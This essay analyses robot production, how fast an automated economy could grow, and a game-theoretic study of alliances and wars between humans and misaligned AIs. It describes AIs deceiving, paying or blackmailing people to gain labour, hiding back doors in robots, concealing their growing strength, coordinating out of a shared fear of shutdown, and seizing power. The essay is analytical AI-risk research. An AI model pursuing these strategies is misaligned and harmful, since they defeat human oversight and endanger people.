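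Most robot parts would not run short, but precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, would. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if none went to other uses. The supply of another kind of reducer sets the same limit. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers, though Denain and Rivière note that better software has often made up for simple hardware. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière expect production to at least quadruple by 2030.

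Their main estimate assumes that demand surges at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Past surges in production, such as that of American aircraft in the Second World War, suggest a higher range of 10 to 30 million.

A robot that worked around the clock would put in about four times the hours of a human worker, so ten million robots could replace 40 million people if they were as capable as people and rarely broke down. That is within Cotra's guess of tens of millions of people for today's AI systems. On these figures, factories might need only a few years to make enough robots, so manufacturing does not explain a wait of decades. The estimate assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, with no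 help from superintelligent AI and little from the robots themselves.

### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, wrote *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series about robots that build robots. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could rearm. Binder takes the American tables for 2017 and assumes that robots and computers do all the work, while production methods otherwise stay the same.

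The calculation starts from where each industry's output goes:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B*(d*x*/d*t*) + *c*.

Here *x* is a list of what every industry produces in a year. *Ax* is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car. *Dx* replaces equipment that has worn out, *B*(d*x*/d*t*) is the new equipment that industries need in order to expand, and *c* is what people consume. Binder leaves out foreign trade. If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate *g*, the equation becomes

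*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

The value of *g* that solves this with positive output in every industry is the fastest rate at which the economy could keep growing. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

An invented economy with two industries shows how this works. One makes materials, and the other makes machines, including robots. It takes 75 machines to produce 100 tons of materials a year, and another 50 to turn those materials into 100 new machines. If a tenth of the 125 machines wear out each year, 12.5 of the new ones replace them and 87.5 are left for expansion. Since 87.5 is 70 percent of 125, the economy grows at a rate of 0.7 a year. If growth is continuous, and three-fifths of the added machines go to making materials and two-fifths to making machines, the economy doubles in almost exactly one year.

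The economy in this example can keep doubling because it has no human workers. If every machine needed an operator, growth would stop once every available person had a machine. Growth also depends on how long the machines last. If they lasted 15 months on average instead of ten years, all 100 new ones would replace old ones, and the economy would not grow.

Binder's own figures come from 398 industries, plus robots and computing. The table assumes that factories run around the clock except for realistic downtime, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

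| Assumption added | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Labor is free | 10 months |
| Robots and computing replace labor at a cost | 11 months |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 12 months |
| Factories and equipment take time to build | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

Robots cost little in this model compared with what they produce. A $30,000 robot that works day and night, doing work that would pay a person $30 an hour, pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the figure in the second row rises from 11 months to 18. Binder also finds broadly similar rates for other industrial countries, so the result is not specific to the United States.

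These are the growth rates of an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the present economy, which makes far more consumer goods and services, and assumes that consumption is not allowed to fall. In that case, energy output takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. There are more than 20 million robots after about four years, which is roughly in line with Epoch AI's estimates. Binder thinks more people might work in factories early in this period than before, because the boom would make their output so valuable. An AI's need for human workers could therefore rise for a while before it fell.

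Binder later let production methods change, using only technology that exists or has existed, and reached a central estimate of four to eight months. Automated firms would not need offices for human staff. They would also prefer cheap equipment that wore out sooner, since a machine built to last thirty years offers little advantage in an economy that doubles every year. Some old methods would become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less equipment per ton of steel, which is a good trade when robots are cheap. This estimate is less certain than the one-year figure because nobody has run these methods together or with robot labor.

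### What the calculation leaves open

Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This seems right, because Binder assumes that AI systems can do every job in the production stack, which Lee doubts. If Lee is right about repairs and the last 1 percent of tasks, Binder's arithmetic could be correct and still not apply for fifty years.

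Binder argues that if machines could do all but one task in 20, production could still grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of people, because the workers who had done the other 19 could take on the remaining one. He expects that someone would have automated that task by then.

This is a good answer about growth but not about dependence, because if the remaining task is essential, production still falls to zero when people stop doing it. In Cotra's terms, an economy could grow twentyfold without reaching adequacy. An AI could own thousands of robot factories and still be unable to survive without the people who fix a particular kind of motor.

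Averages for whole industries may also hide a bottleneck. ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines take a long time to build, and more money might not shorten the wait by much. Binder doubts that chips would hold growth back, because they make up a small share of the equipment that a fast-growing economy needs, but he has not studied the question in detail. That share matters less for an AI population, which could do without many of the goods in the tables but not without chips.

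Oil is another limit. Binder calculates that building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half, before counting construction delays and consumption. He expects slow adoption to delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most. Regulation could delay it longer, but any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't, so he doubts that a ban would last everywhere.

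The economists Trammell and Korinek agree that automating production would greatly speed up growth, even without automated research. They find that automating research would hasten this speedup but might not cause it alone. This is a reason for caution in inferring Cotra's production dates from her research dates, since AI researchers might design better robots, but people or machines would still have to build them.

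### When AI systems direct a small human workforce

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion. Their colleagues Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divided the industrial explosion into three stages in 2025. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories build more robot factories, doubling about once a year at first. In the third, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

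Binder's doubling time of about a year is close to Davidson and Hadshar's figure for robot factories. Both estimates start from existing technology, so their agreement is less impressive than if they had used very different evidence. The period before this doubling begins, when AI systems supply the knowledge and people do the physical work, matters more for dependence.

Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population that relied on a thousand unskilled people. The people would wear head cameras and get instructions from the AI through earpieces, while millions of robots did most of the physical work. Lee thought such an arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people would refuse to take part. He did not think a thousand people would be enough, and guessed it would take tens of millions.

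Today an AI needs particular experts, such as the technicians in Taiwan who know why a certain machine fails. An AI that had learned what they know could use the earpieces to instruct almost anyone who was willing and physically able. It would still need human workers, but each would be easy to replace and so would have much less bargaining power. An AI's dependence on any group of people can therefore fall even if the number of people it needs stays the same.

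Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether AI systems need a million people, 100,000 or 1,000. A misaligned AI would probably struggle to coerce or recruit a million people, but it might manage a few thousand who were frightened or sympathetic. If it needed 30 million people now and the number halved every year, it would need fewer than a million after five years, but fewer than a thousand only after about fifteen. Lee's last few tasks could keep a small workforce necessary long after most of the stack had been automated.

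Robots would also take over different parts of the stack at different times. They might learn to maintain a solar farm years before they could run a chip factory. An AI with its own solar farm and a large stock of chips could then withstand a shutdown by the local utility and do without people for several years, even though it would not be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether a self-sufficient AI population exists. People would still do odd jobs throughout the AI supply chain, and it would be unclear how hard they were to replace. Companies would have no reason to find out by sending everyone home, since machines that could barely manage alone would produce far more with human help. An AI could practice particular jobs or run one factory without people for a month, but a month is too short to show whether it could replace a worn-out transformer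 or keep a mine open for ten years.

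## Which alliances to expect before and after AIs can sustain themselves

An alliance's value depends on how its members' strengths combine. Before 1914, Britain and France could pool their ships and soldiers. Two AI systems without power plants have no comparable strength to pool, but robots would give them some.

### When strengths add up and when they don't

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, questioned the usual assumption that a group's protection is the sum of what its members contribute. He imagined a low island where each resident builds one stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so an extra meter anywhere else protects nobody. Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler (1994), in *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances*, applied rules like this one to real alliances, including the one between Britain, France and Russia.

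An AI system has a similar weak point, but between two kinds of capacity rather than two members. Let *C* be cognitive capacity, such as planning and research, and *P* be physical capacity, such as workers, machines and power plants. Suppose a party's strength is the lesser of the two, because plans need someone to carry them out and workers need plans. Allies pool both kinds of capacity.

Two AIs each have *C* = 10 and *P* = 0. People have *C* = 4 and *P* = 10. If the AIs join forces, they have *C* = 20 but still *P* = 0, so their strength is 0. People alone have a strength of 4. People and one AI together have *C* = 14 and *P* = 10, so their strength is 10.

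In this example, the AIs gain nothing by allying with each other, while an alliance of people and one AI is more than twice as strong as people alone. Adding the other AI would not help, because physical capacity already limits the alliance. People could therefore choose between the AIs, and each AI would risk being left out. The numbers are invented, and 0 is too low for an AI that could break into banks, though even that AI would stop running without electricity.

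In this example the AIs are harmless on their own, so people don't need an ally against them, but they might want one against other people. Suppose humanity consists of two hostile countries, each with *C* = 2 and *P* = 5. Each country has a strength of 2 alone and 5 with an AI. A second AI would add nothing to either country, so the AIs would be most useful, and could probably get the best terms, on opposite sides. The result would be two opposing alliances, each including both people and AI.

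*Complementarity in alliances* (Gannon 2025) found that between 1970 and 2014, allied states specialized more in different military capabilities when they agreed about which threats they faced and when influence over decisions was unequal. Gannon presents this as a challenge to the idea of like units, but the effect of unequal influence also gives Waltz some support, since he expected specialization in hierarchies. A government and a misaligned, independent AI would lack these conditions, because they would agree about few threats and neither would readily follow the other. Unlike states, though, an AI without robots can't choose whether to specialize.

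### Human labor without humanity's consent

An AI can get human labor without an alliance with people as a whole. Suppose each of the two AIs pays, deceives or threatens enough people to control 3 units of physical capacity. People are left with 4 of their 10 units, but they could only direct 4 anyway, so their strength is still 4. Each AI now has a strength of 3, and together they have 6, so an alliance of the AIs against people makes sense again, even though neither AI has built a robot yet.

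*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, describes how AIs might recruit such people. Some would accept a promise of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. These recruits could rent servers and buy property, which the authorities would find hard to distinguish from other human property. AIs might also threaten company leaders, make a deal with a government, or have factory workers unknowingly build robots with hidden back doors.

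Coercion on a large scale needs willing helpers. In 1944 more than seven million foreigners were working in Germany, most of them under compulsion, and the system relied on many German guards, police and foremen. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that a tyrant might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards by their opinions. An AI without robots would also need willing human helpers. It could blackmail people without such helpers, but a blackmailed engineer can confess or secretly damage the equipment.

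An AI that could talk unskilled workers through repairs would have many more people to choose from. So until robots can do this work, the case against expecting an all-AI alliance depends on how well people can withhold their labor from AIs. Governments could monitor a few chip factories fairly closely, but monitoring every electrician would be much harder.

### When AIs have robots of their own

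Robots would give each AI physical capacity that it wouldn't have to take from people. In the table, the AIs' cognitive capacity stays at 10 and people's capacities don't change.

| Physical capacity of each AI | Strength of one AI | Two AIs together | People alone | People with one AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 14 |

We can work out which ally an AI would choose by assuming that the stronger side always wins, that equally matched sides have even chances, and that the winning allies then fight each other. These assumptions are harsh, but they suit parties who don't trust each other.

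When each AI has 3 units of physical capacity and people have 4, people are the strongest single party. If one AI helped people defeat the other, it would then face people alone and lose. If it helped the other AI defeat people, it would have an even chance in the fight that followed. So it sides with the other AI, as the balancing claim predicts.

When each AI has 8 units, its strongest rival is the other AI. If the two AIs defeated people together, each would again have an even chance against the other. If one AI sided with people instead, that alliance would defeat the other AI by 14 to 8, and the AI that had sided with people would then defeat them by 8 to 4. Balancing now favors an alliance with people, even though an alliance between the AIs would be stronger.

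This wouldn't make people safe, since their ally would turn on them as soon as it had won. They would do better to keep both AIs in existence by helping whichever was losing and stopping before it won, as Britain long tried to do with the powers of continental Europe. That works only while the AIs are closely matched and hostile. If each AI had a strength of 100, people's strength of 4 would rarely decide the outcome, and the AIs might prefer to make a deal that left people out.

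The outcome of a real war is less certain. If each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength, an AI with a strength of 8 has a 40 percent chance of winning a three-way fight. Joining the other AI leaves that chance unchanged, because together they defeat people 80 percent of the time and each then wins half of those cases. Joining people raises the AI's chance to 42 percent and people's chance from 20 to 21 percent.

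These small gains arise because people's spare physical capacity complements the AI's spare cognitive capacity. Their separate strengths of 8 and 4 add up to 12, but together they have a strength of 14. *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas, 1998) finds that, in three-sided contests in general, two parties ally only if joining forces brings increasing returns. The allies then tend to be the weaker parties, which here would be people and the weaker AI.

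But more complementarity doesn't always make alliances more likely. In *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, Konishi and Pan (2021) found that alliances formed when allies' efforts were moderately complementary, but not when they were nearly interchangeable or too complementary. In their model, allies choose how much effort to make and later fight each other over the prize, whereas the table takes each party's contribution as given. The table may therefore exaggerate how easily people and an AI could work together.

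Such an alliance might also use up much of what people have. Niou and Zeigler found in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* that allies who distrust each other commit more resources to the fight, which makes them more likely to win, but the weaker ally has to commit a larger share of its resources. People who joined an AI they couldn't trust might win the war but be poorly prepared for whatever came next.

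### Two views of a world with many AIs

Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that a balance of power among many AI systems won't protect humanity if the AIs want different things from people and are willing to coordinate. The outcome then depends on how many AIs there are and what resources they have, compared with humanity's. He is replying to people who hope that such a balance would protect humanity because no single system could overpower all the others.

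He expects the number of AI copies to be large. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year. In the illustration this number is only *C*, and 300 million copies, however skilled at engineering, would still have a strength of 0 without a power station.

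Karnofsky addresses this in Cold Takes. He expects the AIs to acquire one or more "headquarters," where they could run servers and build robots with people's help. They would arm until governments hesitated to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack many small countries. His reply therefore works once the AIs have physical capacity, and it gives a plausible account of how they might get it.

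Karnofsky says little about why AIs would coordinate. A footnote in Cold Takes suggests that they could email each other, which explains how they would communicate but not why they would trust each other. He compares them to a population waiting for a good moment to revolt. Rebels usually share a grievance, and AIs might share a fear of being shut down. But rebels also often fall out after they win, and AIs with conflicting goals could foresee this and be less willing to cooperate.

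In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude nearly the opposite, that several superintelligent AIs would probably be safer for people than one. Suppose that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many AIs survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. Even if most were hostile, people might have some influence in a coalition, as small states do.

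This reasoning depends on the AIs' values varying independently. AI companies use similar methods and data, so their systems might all go wrong in the same way, in which case having more of them would help much less. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that long wars between AIs could kill human bystanders.

In this model of war between AIs, the leading AI wins if it can prepare an attack before a follower catches up and prepares a defense. If the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the follower is 15 days behind and its defense takes 3 days, the follower is safe from day 18, before the attack is ready. Attacking becomes less attractive as the number of AIs grows, because each additional rival adds another defense to beat and an attacker that fails may lose its trade with the others.

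Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think this model suits a war between AIs and people, partly because disempowering humanity would be more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. Physical capacity matters a great deal in a conventional war. An AI that could destroy a rival AI with software alone might still be unable to occupy a city.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether AIs can keep bargains. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that they can't, because a leading AI could accept a follower's concessions and still gain by attacking, though they allow that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word. If AIs can't keep bargains, it would be hard to hold together either Karnofsky's coalition of AIs or the coalition between AIs and people that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope for, in which people would probably be the weaker partner. If AIs can keep bargains,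 both coalitions become possible, and people would have to offer an AI better terms than other AIs did.

### Why people might attack first

An agreement that people and AIs made while the AIs still needed people would also have to last after robots ended that need. Suppose the two sides divide 1 unit of output now and another unit later. The AI side would have a 0.2 chance of winning a war now and a 0.7 chance later. The winner takes all the output from then on, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 per period.

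Fighting now gives people a 0.8 chance of getting 2 units, minus 0.2 in losses, for an expected 1.4. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole first unit now and 0.2 later, because fighting later would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to them and an AI side that sets the terms has no reason to offer more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2, so people do better by attacking now.

| | People get | AI side gets |
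|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Peace, with the AI side setting the later terms | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Peace, with people getting 0.8 in each period | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Both sides would prefer the last arrangement to war. But in the later period the AI side could take 0.8 after promising to take only 0.2, and no authority could stop it. People know this in advance, so the promise doesn't prevent the war.

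Fearon points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the declining side in this situation fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack and the two sides understand each other. Proof that an AI would never start a war would therefore not be enough to reassure people, because the AI could still demand most of the output.

In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. He thinks Germany's fear probably didn't cause the war by itself, but it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

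*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Bargaining is sure to fail if the rising side's value of fighting grows from one period to the next by more than war would destroy. In the example, the AI side's value of fighting grows by 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.6, and a war now would destroy the same amount, so the condition is just short of being met. If the AI side asked for no more than 0.6 later, people would get 1.4 in total, as much as they could get by fighting. If the AI side's chance of winning rose to 0.8, bargaining would fail even if it later asked for no more than it could get by fighting.

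The AI side has a reason to hide its growth. States often exaggerate their strength to get better terms, but a rising power that admits how strong it will soon be gives its rivals a reason to attack before it grows stronger. In Fearon's account of the war of 1904, Japan's leaders thought they had about an even chance of beating Russia, while the Russians were almost sure Japan would lose. The Japanese couldn't correct this belief without weakening their own plan of attack. An AI that had learned to run a chip factory might likewise keep asking human engineers for help. People who knew it might do this would have less reason to believe an AI that really did still need them.

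The example treats people as one party, which makes an early attack look easier than it would be. Governments would have to agree on it, and some would be earning a great deal from the AIs. A country that stayed out of the war could keep its trade while others paid for the fighting. Divided governments might therefore miss their chance to attack. There would then be no war, but people would get the poor terms they had feared.

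### Slower shifts, guarantees and lasting need

A smaller shift would remove the reason to attack. If the AI side's chance of winning rose only to 0.4, people could expect at least 0.5 in the later period, and peace would be worth up to 1.5 to them. Powell shows that when both sides are very patient and the declining side makes the offers, they fight if the rising side's chance of winning jumps by more than *d* / (1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of the output that war would destroy. If *d* is one fifth, the threshold is 25 percentage points.

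Spreading the shift over a few months wouldn't help much, because people could see where it was heading. The shift would have to be slow enough for the AI side to compensate people along the way. As a rough illustration, suppose people discount the future by 5 percent a year, so an income of 1 a year forever is worth 20 to them now. If they have an 80 percent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the output, fighting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 20 = 12.8, the same as an income of 0.64 a year forever.

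Each percentage point that the AI side gains reduces this value by 0.16. To get people to wait a year, the AI side can offer them at most that year's whole output, which is 0.36 more than 0.64. That makes up for a rise of no more than about two points a year. The safe pace increases as people's position gets worse, but going from a 20 to a 70 percent chance would still take about 15 years. Many forecasts put much less time than that between capable AI and automated industry.

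Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow, including limits on AI systems improving other AI systems. This is a sensible response, but an agreement on such limits has its own commitment problem, because an AI that accepts an off-switch or gives up the right to improve itself also gives up power it would need to enforce the rest of the deal.

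The same difficulty arises whenever the thing being traded is a source of strength. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939, which followed Finland's refusal to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad. The Finns doubted that Stalin would stop at the islands. In later work that Powell discusses, Fearon showed that concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly, but a concession that changes it a lot at once can.

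Robots could make an AI self-sufficient suddenly. An AI that needed people only to repair one type of motor could manage without them once it learned to do that repair. Selling it the repair manual might then matter more than selling it a thousand robots had earlier, and the seller might not realize this.

Fearon's model needs a third party who could guarantee agreements, and it is hard to see who could guarantee one between humanity and its most capable AIs. But the AI side could limit its own strength. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away some of the sources of its power, and that states in the old European balance of power sometimes let their rivals take compensating territory. If the AI side left all chip factories under secure human control, it might keep its later chance of winning at 0.4. It would then get at least 0.5 from peace, compared with 0.2 from a war now,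 so limiting its strength would be in its interest.

People could instead try to commit to fighting later unless they received 0.4. If they succeeded, the AI side would lose nothing by agreeing, since it would keep 0.6 whether it agreed or fought, and peace would be worth as much to people as attacking now. The system that Salib and Goldstein suggest for crippling chip production in a war might make this threat more believable, but it would have to keep working as the AIs got better at finding and disabling it.

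Mutual need could make war more damaging. People's need for AIs makes war less likely partly by making surrender more attractive. If people relied on AIs so heavily that war would reduce their payoff by 0.4 in each period, fighting now would be worth only 0.8 to them, and they would prefer even a peace that gave them 1 now and nothing later. An AI side that set the later terms could then give them nothing, because their threat to fight would no longer be believable.

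People would be better off if an AI continued to need them, because they could refuse to work if the later terms were too harsh, rather than having to fight. This helps only while their work is hard to replace. It therefore only delays the commitment problem unless something makes the need permanent, which profitable trade alone would not do.

Powell describes another reason for war that can remain even when the balance of power is stable, which is that staying armed uses up resources. Suppose the AI side's chance of winning stays at 0.2 and people keep 0.9 in each period, but have to use 0.25 each period to guard against the AIs. Peace then leaves them with 1.3 over the two periods, less than the 1.4 they could expect from a war that removed the threat. Reliable monitoring that takes few resources would therefore reduce the danger even if AI progress stopped.

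### Whether robots would make AIs like units

Robots could let AIs do tasks like those of states without giving them political autonomy, since a company that automated its whole supply chain would still own its AI systems. Balance-of-power theory would then apply to the government of the company's home country, and the AIs would be part of that government's strength.

A self-sufficient AI population would also find it harder to escape than a single model would, because it would depend on power plants and factories, which can't be sent over a network the way a model's files can. The AIs would have to stay where this infrastructure was and, like a rebel province, resist whichever government claimed the land.

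If AIs could sustain themselves, they would be more like states. That would make them more capable of fighting people, but it might also make it easier for both sides to stop short of total war. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies hold back by recognizing obvious stopping points, such as coastlines or the line between soldiers and civilians. These limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities for people to spare, and its data centers may stand in the middle of human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica.

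For humans and AIs to be like units, people also have to keep doing these tasks themselves. In 2015 the US Naval Academy, which had dropped navigation by the stars years before, began teaching it again because an enemy might be able to disable GPS satellites. Restoring that skill was cheap, but maintaining factories and armies that could work without AI would cost far more, particularly if they were worse than the automated ones.

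Waltz's theory supports opposite predictions about whether governments will keep their own capacity. Fear of dependence should make them keep it, but competition should make them give it up if automated forces win wars, just as competition with Germany led Britain to switch its navy to imported oil. Planned Obsolescence describes a process that ends with every country relying entirely on an automated military, at which point AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

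The two sides would then be unlike again, but with the dependence reversed. Suppose each AI has reached *C* = 100 and *P* = 100, while people can supply only 1 unit of physical capacity without AI-run machines. People alone would have a strength of 1, and allying with them would raise an AI's strength from 100 to 101. They would add almost as little to an AI's strength as one AI without robots could add to another's.

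People would still want an AI's protection, and very unequal alliances do exist. Turney (2017), in *Putting Power on Paper*, argues that major and minor powers often ally for different reasons and don't simply pool their capabilities. Iceland, which has no army, relied on NATO for its defense and let American forces use a base at Keflavik from 1951 to 2006. The United States wanted Iceland's location in the middle of the North Atlantic but wasn't prepared to seize it. People could offer an AI land and resources, but they would have to hope that it was equally unwilling to take them by force.

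Robots would therefore restore only part of the likeness Waltz had in mind, and possibly not for long. This partial likeness would last from when independent AIs could support themselves until people no longer could. If governments handed their industry and defense over to AIs before AIs could do without people, the two sides would never be alike. They would need each other at first, and later people would depend on AIs that no longer needed them.
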